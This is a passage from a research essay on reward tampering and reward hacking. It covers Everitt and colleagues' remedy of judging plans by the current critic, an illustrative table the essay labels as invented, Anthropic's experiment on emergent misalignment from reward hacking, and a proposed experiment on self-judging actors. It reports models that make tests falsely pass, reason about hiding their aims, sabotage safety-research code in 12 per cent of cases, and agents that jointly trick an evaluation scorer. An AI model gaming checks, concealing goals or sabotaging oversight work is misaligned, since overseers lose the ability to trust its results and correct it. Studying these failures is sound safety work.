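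*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes tampering with the reward function from tampering with its inputs. One remedy for tampering with the function is to have the agent judge future outcomes by its current reward function, rather than by what it predicts a changed function would return. The numbers below are invented to compare the two rules.

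| Plan | True value | Score from the present critic | Score the agent would later receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the task | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Rewrite the critic | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Exploit a mistake in the critic | 1 | 20 | 20 |

An agent that maximises the score it will later receive rewrites the critic. If the present critic judges its plans instead, the agent has no incentive to do this, because rewriting the critic scores 0. But the agent still prefers exploiting the critic's mistake, which scores 20, to doing the task, which scores 8. Protecting a critic from interference therefore does not solve the problem of bad plans that the critic rates highly.

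These agents maximise their objectives by definition, so the theory predicts what such an agent would do, but not whether training a language model produces one. A self-judge that changes during training could also drift in the actor's favour without the actor planning to tamper with it.

### What learned cheating does to other behaviour

In November 2025, Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, an experiment by MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues on how reward hacking generalises. They taught a pretrained model about ways to cheat, either through additional training documents or through its prompt. They then trained it on programming tasks from Anthropic's real training environments that they knew were vulnerable to cheating. For instance, a model could end a program early in a way that made the tests appear to pass.

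The model learned to cheat and began to misbehave in ways that the training had never rewarded. Half of its responses to simple questions about its goals contained reasoning about hiding its real aims. When asked to work on code for a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the work in 12 per cent of cases. Ordinary safety training on chat-style prompts restored good behaviour in similar conversations, but some misbehaviour remained when the model acted as an agent.

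The researchers also told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. It still learned to cheat, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. They suggest that without this instruction, the model had come to associate cheating with bad conduct in general. Models that exploited the same tests behaved very differently elsewhere depending on how the prompt had presented the exploit, so high scores and visible cheating in training are not enough to predict what an actor will do in a new setting.

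The result does not show that the model aimed at approval. Sabotaging research code brought it no reward, so a change in its general character would explain the sabotage better than trying to get high scores would. The researchers had also told the model how to cheat and chosen tasks where cheating worked.

By contrast, agents in an OpenAI evaluation worked together for days to trick the scorer into accepting cheats, according to Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It summarises an investigation by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research.

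The scores in both cases came from outside the actor, from program tests in Anthropic's experiment and from the evaluation's scorer in OpenAI's. A test can have a precise loophole that works every time, while a self-judge's errors may be vaguer and change during training. The wider misbehaviour might also depend on the model recognising that it is cheating. Zhou's actor may not have recognised this, since it approved most of the wrong answers it wrote. On the other hand, an actor that shares its critic's weights has better access to the critic's standards than to those of an unseen test program.

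Researchers could test this directly by training an actor on its own verdicts, then telling it that a different judge, with an opposite and harmless preference, will score its next answers. An actor that aims at approval would adapt to the new judge, while one with fixed habits would keep its usual style. Since language models also adapt when they are following instructions, the researchers would need to compare the trained actor with the same model before training and with one trained on correct answers. They could also look inside the actor for a prediction of the judge's verdict. Finding one would prove little, because a model that judges its own answers needs that information for judging, so they would also have to change the prediction while the actor is writing and see whether the answer changes.
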